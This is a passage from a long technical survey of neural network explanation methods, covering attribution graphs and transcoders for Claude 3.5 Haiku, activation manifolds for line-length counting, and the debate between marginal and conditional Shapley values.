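Böhle and colleagues tested their explanations by putting pictures of different classes into a grid, usually three by three, and measuring how much of the positive attribution for each class fell on the right picture. For every architecture they tried, the built-in explanations did better than post-hoc methods applied to either the same B-cos networks or conventional ones. The test is useful because the right location is known, but it assumes that the network processes each picture in the grid as it would on its own. It also measures only where the evidence is, so it would not detect the missing negative effect in the two-feature example.

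## The view that the explanation lies in the network's internal features

ProtoPNet and B-cos networks have explanations built into their design, but most networks don't. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead look for the steps of the computation inside ordinary trained networks. They argue that pixels and tokens are the wrong units for an explanation, because a network converts them into internal features and computes the output from those.

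*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". An attribution over the tokens can credit "Dallas", "capital" and "state", but not "Texas", which isn't in the prompt. One network might first identify the state and then its capital, while another might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The two could have identical attributions for this prompt and still fail on different questions. They differ in their activations, the numbers that their internal units output.

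### How layers separate the classes

At each layer of an image classifier, pictures of dogs produce a set of activation vectors, which researchers call the class manifold (or object manifold) for dogs. The class scores are linear functions of the last layer's activations, so the earlier layers must arrange the class manifolds to be separable by flat boundaries. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes how successive layers can turn inseparable manifolds into separable ones.

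For example, suppose one class consists of the numbers −1 and 1, and the other of the number 0. No single threshold separates them. A layer that computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) and adds the results gives 1 for the first class and 0 for the second, so a threshold of 0.5 then separates them.

*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) relates the shape of these manifolds to classification capacity, which is roughly the number of manifolds per activation dimension that a flat boundary can usually separate into two randomly assigned groups. Capacity is higher when the manifolds are small, have few dimensions and have uncorrelated centres. *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) reports these properties for ImageNet classes in GoogLeNet, an image network. The manifolds' radius fell systematically from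 layer to layer and their centres became less correlated, but their effective dimension fell less. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) applies the same measures to language models.

*Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that in networks trained on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the estimated intrinsic dimension rose in the first layers and fell in the last ones. Each ReLU step multiplied the estimate by about 1.16. Schulte and Rügamer proved that the early increase cannot be a rise in the true dimension.

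The GoogLeNet result supports the claim that the network gradually makes classes separable through its internal representations. But the result is a summary over many images. To explain one output, researchers need smaller units that they can follow from layer to layer.

### Why single neurons are not enough

Most of a network's neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes individual neurons poor units for explaining a prediction. This is commonly attributed to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by encoding each concept as a direction in activation space.

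Two neurons can represent three concepts if the concepts' directions are 120 degrees apart, as with (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When one concept is present, measuring the activations along its direction gives 1, while measuring along either of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU sets to 0. The network can therefore read each concept correctly, although the first neuron responds to all three. When two concepts are present, the reading for each of them drops to 0.5, so the arrangement works best when few concepts are active at a time.

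This suggests searching for a large set of directions, called sparse features, of which only a few are active on any given text. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues use these features to build a replacement model, a second network that imitates the first but consists partly of units that people can interpret.

### Training the replacement model

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, which keeps a vector for each token. Attention layers move information between tokens, and the attention pattern specifies how much each token receives from the others. Feed-forward layers then transform each token's vector separately. The replacement model keeps the attention layers and replaces the feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones:

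$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the token's vector at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ contains the features' activations, and $\hat y^\ell$ approximates the original feed-forward layer's output $y^\ell$. A JumpReLU leaves its input unchanged above a threshold and outputs zero below it. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on active features:

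$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat y^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell, i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert\, a^{\ell}_i\big)$$

The tanh levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs little more than a moderately active one, and the penalty roughly counts active features. The researchers trained transcoders for Haiku and for a small research model with 18 layers. The largest versions had these properties:

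| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Average number of active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

To interpret a feature, the researchers mostly look at texts on which it is active and at the tokens whose scores it raises. For example, they give the label "Texas" to a feature that is active on references to Texas.

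### From one prompt to a graph

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues run the original network on it and record the attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalise the vectors. They hold both fixed and add a constant correction at each layer and token for whatever the features failed to reconstruct. The resulting local replacement model has exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the two models share a mechanism.

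Fixing these quantities makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. If $a_s$ is the activation of a source feature and $w_{s\to t}$ the rate at which it changes the input to a target feature, then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

where $h_t$ is the target's total input before its threshold. The first formula is Input × Gradient applied between internal features. Its implicit baseline of zero is easier to justify here than for pixels, because each feature is inactive on most text.

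These effects are the edges of an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the corrections (called error nodes) and the possible output tokens. Edges alone don't determine what happens when a feature is removed, because the features it affects still have thresholds. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1 has two incoming edges of 0.6 each. Its activation is 1.2, but removing either source leaves a total of 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls to 0.

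Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and scale those entering each node to sum to 1. If $M$ is the matrix of scaled edges, the total influence along paths of every length is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

If a Dallas feature supplied 90% of the input to a Texas feature, and the Texas feature supplied 70% of the input to a "say Austin" feature, the path through Texas would have a strength of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The researchers keep only the nodes in the graph with the most influence on the output and the most important edges between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, and loses about 20% of the influence.

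Finally, the researchers group similar features by hand, because no automatic method worked well enough for all their cases. When the 18-layer model completes an acronym for the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers treat the three features as one group.

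### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, the "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the "capital" features activate features that favour naming a capital. Both routes lead to features that raise the score for "Austin". Direct edges also run from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the graph shows both the two-step route and a shortcut, which no attribution over tokens could do.

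A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing groups of features in the original network:

| Change to the activations | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" features weaken, and the network names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" features weaken, but "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The network completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
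| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The network answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers took the "California" features from a second prompt, in which Oakland replaces Dallas. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects of any changes, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

However, some of the agreement is automatic. The researchers compute the altered feed-forward outputs once and hold them fixed up to a chosen layer, which forces direct effects before that layer to match the graph. Effects further along the chain do test the graph, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the network's output. They consider the interventions in general a coarse check. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several layer ranges and use the one with the largest effect, which probably makes the mechanism look stronger than it would at a layer fixed in advance.

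### How much of the computation a graph captures

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even their graphs capture only a small part of the network's mechanisms. Anthropic adds that understanding a graph takes hours of work, even for short prompts.

The reconstruction errors of 11.5% and 21.7% measure how badly the features reproduce the feed-forward outputs, not how much of a particular decision remains unexplained. To estimate the unexplained share, Ameisen and colleagues trace the influence on the output back to where it enters the graph. When the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", about 61% of the influence comes from tokens in the prompt and the other 39% from error nodes, which have no inputs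 and no interpretation. A more lenient score, with partial credit for explaining a node's immediate inputs, is 80%. These figures are for the full graph, before pruning removes part of it.

A stricter test runs the replacement model without corrections. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so this figure excludes the easiest predictions. Errors from early layers also accumulate in this test, whereas in an attribution graph the corrections remove them.

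Fixing the attention patterns also means that the graph doesn't explain why the network attended to particular words. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the network attended to that word. It probably did so because the word followed "Aunt". Similarly, in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the option marked B but doesn't show how the network identified 1945 as correct. In both cases, the fixed attention pattern contains the part of the computation that someone would most want to understand.

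The graph also omits inactive features, even though their inactivity can matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, but features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers a question about a famous person, one has to know that the suppressed features would otherwise have been active. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts with known and unknown names, so they again needed more than one input.

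### A number stored along a curve

An attribution graph treats features as separate items, but some quantities vary continuously. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) trace one such case in much more detail in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which first appeared in October 2025. They examine how Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. People can see when a line is nearly full, but the network receives only tokens, which vary in length.

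In the main example, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the last one already has 42. The next word would be "aluminum", which needs nine more characters including the space, so the network predicts a line break. The attribution graph shows features for the current position and for the width of the previous line. Together these activate features for the distance to the edge, which combine with features for the next word to predict the break.

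Ten features represent the position in the line, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. The ranges overlap, and two features are usually active at once. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the network's activations for each position from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. This curve is an activation manifold, a low-dimensional set of internal states. It has one dimension because the character count alone determines each point on it.

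A simple linear formula could predict the count from the activations with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. That might suggest that the network stores the count along a straight line, but the curve has two advantages. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable positions would require either very long vectors or very small gaps. A curve can also turn, which makes it easier to compare two counts. A simplified version places count $i$ at an angle on a circle:

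$$v(i) = (\cos i\theta,\ \sin i\theta)$$

Rotating $v(i)$ by $m$ steps gives $v(i+m)$. Its product with the vector for line width $k$ is

$$v(i+m)\cdot v(k) = \cos\big((k - i - m)\theta\big)$$

which is largest when exactly $m$ characters remain. The network's attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, do something similar on the more complicated curve. In the ordinary activations, the directions for equal counts and widths have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. After the transformation in one head, the directions for a count and a slightly larger width have a similarity close to 1. That head cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the network combines several heads with different offsets.

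Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate words that fit from words that don't. On real data, a boundary calculated from averages reached an AUC of 0.91, which means it ranked a case that needed a line break above one that didn't 91% of the time.

Interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly increased the prediction error where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the network predicted a break. The researchers also found character sequences that disrupt the counting when inserted into the text.

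Interpolating between the ten separate features reproduces the curve well, so the study does not show that the features are wrong. They also led the researchers to the curve, after early attempts without a graph had made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. But listing "35 to 55 characters" and "45 to 65 characters" as two reasons for a line break hides that together they represent one number. A comparison that takes a single rotation on the curve becomes a large table of interactions between features. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra complication a "complexity tax". Removing it took a lot of work even for a quantity that is easy to measure, and they have no general method for finding such curves when nobody knows in advance what varies.

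Feature labels can also mislead. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the analysis on openly available models and finds that automatic labels often miss what the features do in counting. Ameisen and colleagues made similar mistakes when labeling features by hand. They first thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, because the example texts didn't show that it was specific to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9.

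### What the replacement model brings with it

The attribution graph for a single prompt depends on the billions of tokens of text used to train the transcoder. That text determines which features exist, and further text determines their labels. The method can therefore fail on a prompt unlike the training data. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.

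The training settings also affect the features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some contexts, and larger transcoders split those contexts more finely. Someone who wants a feature for saying "during" has to combine several.

A transcoder can also fit its training data perfectly and still compute the output differently from the original. In the lending example, a replacement that computes 0.5 × income − tax matches an original that computes 0.1 × income on every applicant. But an attribution graph of the replacement would include a strong negative edge from tax, which the original does not use. Requiring the replacement to match the network at every layer limits such differences but does not eliminate them, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

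The choice of replacement changes the graph. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, a replacement with a separate transcoder for each layer produces a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduces the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out a loop in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthen each other. If the original network contains that loop, the shorter graph describes a mechanism that the network doesn't have.

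To test for such differences, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation with the influence that the graphs predicted was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graphs identify many of the important connections. They also compared the effects of the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the changes in activations pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew quickly over further layers, so a graph is more reliable for a short link than for a long chain. Errors in size were worse for larger transcoders, although these reconstruct the original activations better.

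Independent groups can check these methods on other networks. On Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind present replications and extensions of attribution graphs.

### Activations outside their usual range

Researchers test an attribution graph by editing the network's activations and letting it continue from them, but the edited activations may form a combination that no real text produces. The off-manifold objection to masked pictures therefore applies to these tests too.

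The edits are often large. A sparse feature is normally zero or positive, but researchers usually suppress it by giving it a negative value. In the acronym example, reversing the sign of the group that favours an A as the second letter had little effect on the output until the change was made five times as strong. When Ameisen and colleagues add a feature that was inactive on the prompt, they often set it well above its usual activation. They suspect that stronger changes are needed because their features capture only part of each mechanism. This is plausible, but an effect that appears only at an abnormal strength could also be a reaction to abnormal activations.

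The specific outcome of an intervention helps distinguish these possibilities. Almost any damage to the network could make "Austin" less likely, but it would rarely make "Sacramento" the answer. The arithmetic results are less clear. Haiku correctly completes 36 + 59 with 95, and the graph has one route for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the last digit came from 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. The tens digit stayed the same in both cases, which fits the idea of separate routes, but the graph did not reliably predict the new last digit.

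The counting study uses a gentler intervention, replacing activations with averages over real text, so the edited count stays close to the curve of normal counts. Increasing just one of the ten position features would generally move the activations off that curve. But even the gentler edit creates an unusual combination, because the rest of the network's state still reflects a line of 42 characters.

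Researchers can avoid editing activations by changing the prompt instead. When "Oakland" replaced "Dallas", the graph contained "California" where "Texas" had been, as the two-step account predicts. But this comparison shows only that the features change along with the answer. To test whether the answer depends on the features, researchers have to change them while keeping the prompt fixed, which can produce activations outside the usual range.

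## Whether the network's behaviour on unrealistic inputs belongs in an explanation

Explanations based on masked photographs, blends of two pictures or edited activations rely on how a network responds to conditions it would not normally encounter. Researchers who hold the manifold view reject this evidence, while most who work with gradients or removal accept it. The disagreement is clearest for Shapley values, which average each feature's contribution to the output over all the orders in which the features can be added. For these values, the two sides differ only in what they substitute for the features that have not been added yet.

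Marginal Shapley values take the missing features from a random example, whatever the values of the features that are present. Conditional Shapley values take them only from examples that share those values. If $x_S$ holds the values of the features present and $X$ is a random example, the outputs for a set $S$ are

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

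where $\bar S$ stands for the missing features. Many papers call marginal values interventional or off-manifold, and conditional values observational or on-manifold.

Suppose a function depends only on the first of the two thermometers that always agree, so $f = x_1$. Both readings average 0, and today both are 1.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither reading | 0 | 0 |
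| Output with $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| Output with $x_2$ only | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of $x_1$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Attribution of $x_2$ | 0 | 0.5 |

The results differ only in the third row. The marginal calculation combines a second reading of 1 with random first readings, which creates pairs that cannot occur. The conditional calculation uses only real pairs, so a second reading of 1 means that the first is also 1, and half the credit goes to a thermometer that the function never uses.

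Marginal values also have a weakness, which is that they can differ between functions that agree on every real input. The function $5x_1 - 4x_2$ gives the same output as $x_1$ for every real pair, but its marginal attributions are 5 and −4. Its conditional attributions are still 0.5 and 0.5.

### The case against conditional values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal values with an argument about causes. They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers fed into the algorithm. The temperature of the room affects both thermometers, but someone can type in any value for the second reading without changing the first. Only the typed numbers cause the output. If we set some inputs to fixed values and leave the others with their usual joint distribution, the average output is exactly $v_{\text{marg}}$.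 This calculation requires no assumptions about causal relationships outside the computer.

Observing that the second thermometer reads 1 changes the output one expects, but setting it to 1 does not change the output. On this account, conditional values mix evidence about the output with causes of it. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values but approximated them with marginal ones for convenience. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined with marginal values, and they warn against "improving" it by estimating conditional values more accurately.

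Their experiments add little to the argument. They used linear models and took the correct attribution to be the weight times the feature's difference from its average, which is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model. It is therefore unsurprising that marginal values came closer to it than conditional ones, both on simulated data and on smartphone measurements of human activity.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) objects that conditional values break the rule that a feature the model ignores should get zero credit. In an experiment with data from 442 diabetes patients, a linear model used three of the ten features, but the conditional values also gave credit to the other seven. If a lender has deliberately kept a feature out of a model, such values could wrongly suggest that the model uses it.

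They also show that a simple way of calculating conditional values can fail completely. The method averages the model's output over the patients in the data who match the explained patient on the features present. If no two patients share an exact value, matching on any single feature leaves only the explained patient, so the first feature added gets the whole difference between that patient's output and the average. Each feature comes first equally often, so all ten get the same attribution. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data had this effect. Counting near matches avoids the problem, but the attributions then depend on how close a match has to be. This is a serious practical problem, although it affects how conditional values are estimated and not how they are defined.

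Another of their objections fails. They report that conditional attributions for a sum of two functions can differ from the sum of the attributions for each function. In their example, however, each function has one feature and the sum has two. If one lists both features throughout, each feature gets 11.25 from one function, 2 from the other and 13.25 from the sum, so the attributions do add up. The example does show that conditional values depend on which features one includes.

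### The case for conditional values

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues reply that marginal values depend on outputs that training never controlled, which they argue makes it easy to hide what a model does. For example, someone could hide a function's reliance on the first thermometer by replacing $x_1$ with $x_2$ in the formula. The outputs for real pairs would not change, but the first thermometer's marginal attribution would fall to zero.

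One version of this used census records of about 49,000 people. A neural network learned to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Further training penalised any change in its output when only the recorded sex changed. The altered network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. Averaged over the data, the altered network's marginal value for sex was zero, while the conditional values were similar for the two networks.

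This shows that a marginal value of zero does not make a model fair, since other features can carry the same information. But an auditor cannot tell from the conditional value whether the model uses the sex field. A network that never had access to that field could also have a non-zero conditional value for it if its predictions differ between men and women.

Frye and colleagues' outlier experiment is a stronger challenge to marginal values. Each example had 20 features. In normal examples, all 20 were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In outliers, the first five were close to 0 and the rest close to 1, or the reverse. A detector learned to identify outliers with 100% accuracy. An explanation counted as wrong if the first five features did not get the five largest attributions. The share of marginal explanations that were wrong rose from a quarter with very little noise in the data to two-thirds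 with the most noise. The error rate for conditional values was far lower.

The marginal calculation fails here because it creates outliers. Suppose it keeps feature 7, which is close to 1, and takes the other features from a normal example in which everything is close to 0. This mixture is an outlier, so feature 7 gets credit for a disagreement that is not in the input being explained. The attribution is therefore a poor explanation of what was odd about that input, although someone could defend it as a correct account of the function, since the detector does respond to the mixture this way.

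Conditional values also have a clear meaning when the model outputs the true probability of a label $y$. In that case $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ is $p(y \mid x_S)$, the probability of the label given only the features in $S$, so the attributions describe how informative the features are. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data about drug use, using ten yes-or-no features to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 sets of features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional values of one forest trained on all ten features.

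### Estimating conditional values

With ten yes-or-no features, one can find real examples that match any set of values. With many features or continuous ones there are usually no matches, and Frye and colleagues propose two ways to estimate the conditional output. One trains a variational autoencoder with an extra encoder for incomplete inputs, which then generates realistic values for the missing features. The other trains a surrogate model $g$ to predict the original model's output from an incomplete input, by minimising

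$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x_S))^2\big]$$

over random examples and random sets of features. The guess with the smallest average squared error is the mean, so a perfect surrogate would output $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$. The same error also provides a way to compare the methods:

| Data | Marginal replacement | Autoencoder | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone measurements | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
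| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| MNIST digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

An incomplete input does not determine the output, so even a perfect method has some error. For the drug data, the lowest possible error is 0.0436, and the surrogate nearly reaches it. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many runs of the original model as the autoencoder did. However, each new model requires a new surrogate, while one autoencoder can be used for many models trained on the same data. Marginal replacement has higher errors partly because it estimates a different quantity.

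A particular attribution can be inaccurate even when the average error is low, because each attribution combines small differences between estimated outputs, and the errors in those estimates may not cancel. As with counterfactuals, an odd result could come from the generator or surrogate rather than the network.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that neither marginal nor conditional values are right in general. Marginal values are "true to the model" because they credit only the features the model uses, while conditional values are "true to the data" because they share credit between features that carry the same information.

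The function $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ shows how the sharing works. At an input of (1, 1, 1), with features that average zero, the marginal attributions are 1, 2 and 3, and the conditional ones are the same if the features are independent. If the second and third features are normally distributed with equal variance and correlation $\rho$, the conditional attributions become 1, $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$. As the correlation approaches 1, the second and third attributions both approach 2.5.

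Their example of when to use marginal values is a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. As in the experiments by Janzing and colleagues, this result is almost automatic. The model was linear on the scale they measured, so a feature's marginal value is exactly the change from setting it to its average.

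To test conditional values, researchers used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. They simulated each patient's response to a drug as the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking genes by conditional value recovered more of the 40, because the Lasso had ignored some of them.

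This is better evidence because the list of true genes did not come from either definition. However, Chen and colleagues found that marginal values worked about as well when they replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features. Training the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. For scientific discovery, changing the model may therefore be easier than changing the attribution method.

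More recent papers do not always apply the distinction consistently. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares the two kinds of value on four prediction tasks from US census data. However, it reverses the positions of two earlier papers, listing Frye and colleagues as supporters of the interventional approach and Sundararajan and Najmi as supporters of the observational one. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes a standard setting of TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for decision trees, as observational, but when Frye and colleagues ran that setting on the drug data, its results roughly followed the marginal values. Readers therefore need to check what the software computed rather than rely on the name a study gives it.

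### Objections to both

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. They object to conditional values mainly because redundant features change the result. Adding a third thermometer that always agrees with the other two lowers the conditional attributions from a half each to a third each, although the function still uses only the first. The attributions therefore depend on which thermometers are counted as separate features. Similarly, two audits of the same model could give a sensitive feature different attributions, depending on whether a perfect proxy for it is included as a feature.

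Conditional values at least don't depend on the units, unlike projections onto the tangent space, because knowing someone's tax provides the same information whether it is measured in thousands or tens of thousands.

Kumar and colleagues argue that engineered features are a problem for marginal values. Suppose a dataset contains $x_1$, $x_2$ and their product $x_3 = x_1x_2$. Replacing $x_3$ alone almost always breaks this equation, which holds in every training example. They also cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real data but behave differently on the spliced inputs that KernelSHAP creates, so its explanations made the models look fair.

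### A feature that helps only in combination

Both kinds of value assume that a feature's importance is a single thing to be divided up. Suppressor variables make this hard to maintain. Suppose one microphone records a signal $z$, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, together with a hum $\eta$. A second microphone records only the hum:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad f = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

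The label is $z$. The second microphone's signal, $x_2$, contains no information about the label on its own, but subtracting it from the first microphone's signal, $x_1$, removes the hum. If the hum is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the sign of $x_1$ matches the label 69% of the time, and $x_1 - x_2$ matches it every time. A feature like $x_2$, which is unrelated to the label but improves the prediction when combined with another feature, is called a suppressor.

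Haufe and colleagues drew attention to this case in 2014. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues propose that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. They derive formulas for a more general version of the example and show that taking the gradient, removing features and shuffling their values all give the suppressor some importance. Simulations in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) showed the same problem with SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation.

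Choosing conditional values does not remove it. For two inputs with the label 1, the attributions are:

| Input | Hum | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 2 | 3, −2 | 0.82, 0.18 |
| (−1, −2) | −2 | −1, 2 | 0.38, 0.62 |

With only $x_2$ present, the conditional output is 0, because the hum is unrelated to the label. But adding $x_2$ after $x_1$ does change the output. For the input (−1, −2), the first microphone alone points slightly towards the wrong label, and the second corrects it, so the second gets most of the attribution.

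The linear pattern from Haufe and colleagues does give the suppressor zero. It measures each feature's association with the model's output by their covariance, whether or not the model uses the feature. Here the covariances are 1 and 0. But for the function that uses only one thermometer, the two readings have equal covariance with the output, so the method also credits the reading that the function doesn't use.

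Each answer therefore misleads a different reader. A scientist looking for signs of $z$ in the world might see an attribution of 2 or 0.62 for the second microphone and conclude that it had picked up the signal. An engineer told that the second microphone was unimportant might unplug it, and accuracy would fall from 100% to 69%. Wilming and colleagues' criterion is good for the scientist, but it poorly describes which inputs the model depends on.

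How often suppressors distort explanations of real networks is hard to measure. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, half of which had a watermark regardless of the animal. A network could benefit from detecting the watermark to discount it. Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark, but they also did so for networks trained without watermarks, so suppression cannot be the main reason they highlighted it.

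### What would settle the choice for a given purpose

An auditor can ask whether a lender's model uses the field for sex or whether its predictions differ between men and women. To check the first, the auditor can change that field on many records, leave everything else alone and run the model again. To check the second, the auditor can compare predictions for real men and women. The altered census network would pass the first test but could still fail the second. Neither test requires a Shapley value. If the lender might have tuned the model to pass, the auditor should avoid relying only on unrealistic records, for the reason Slack and colleagues demonstrated.

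Unrealistic inputs can also become realistic. The earlier lending models, 0.1 × income and 0.5 × income − tax, agree only while tax is 0.4 times income. If the government cuts the tax rate to 0.3, an applicant with an income of 100,000 pays 30,000 in tax and scores 1 under the first model and 2 under the second. If approval requires 1.5, only the second model approves the applicant. Before the tax cut, marginal values would have differed between the models, while conditional values would have been identical. An auditor who expects such changes has reason to care about off-manifold behaviour and can test the changes that seem likely.

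When the goal is to learn about the world, the best way to compare explanation methods is to plant known causes in realistic data, as Chen and colleagues did with genes, and see which method finds them. The result applies only to data with similar correlations and to models that predict well. Even then, a high conditional value shows only that a gene is informative. Confirming that it has an effect requires changing its activity in an experiment. *cc-Shapley* (2026) likewise argues that measuring the importance of features together requires causal context.

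Both marginal and conditional attributions are harder to use for advising a person. Suppose the average applicant earns 50,000 and pays 20,000 in tax, and the model's score is 0.5 × income − tax, with both measured in units of 10,000. For an applicant with twice the average income and tax, the marginal attributions are 2.5 for income and −2 for tax, which suggests paying less tax on the same income. The conditional attributions are 0.25 each, which suggests that paying more tax would help. The applicant needs to know the effect of a possible change, including its consequences. For example, earning 10,000 more adds 4,000 in tax and raises the score by 0.1. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a partial remedy, comparing the applicant with a baseline that has the same values for features the applicant cannot change, such as age.

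Even with a single feature, where marginal and conditional values are identical, the attribution may not show which way to change the feature to increase the output. Kumar and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, so a person with $x = 1$ gets an attribution of 2. The output is already at its maximum there, so raising $x$ further would lower it, although the positive attribution may seem to suggest doing so. Lowering $x$ would also reduce the output.

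All these tests depend on someone having chosen a purpose. Without one, more data won't help us choose between the two kinds of value, because their supporters don't disagree about the facts. Janzing et al. and Frye et al. could accept every number in the thermometer table and would still disagree about whether two functions that behave identically on all realistic inputs should get the same explanation. No experiment can show whether a thermometer that the function never reads is part of the reason for its output.

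## Whether an attribution tells a user how the network will behave

The choice between marginal and conditional values depends on what someone counts as a reason, but experiments can test whether attributions predict a network's behaviour. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that, for a large family of methods including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, inferring from a positive attribution for income that a higher income would raise the score can be no better than guessing.

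### An attribution with the wrong sign

Very simple functions are enough to cause the problem. Suppose a model has one feature and computes

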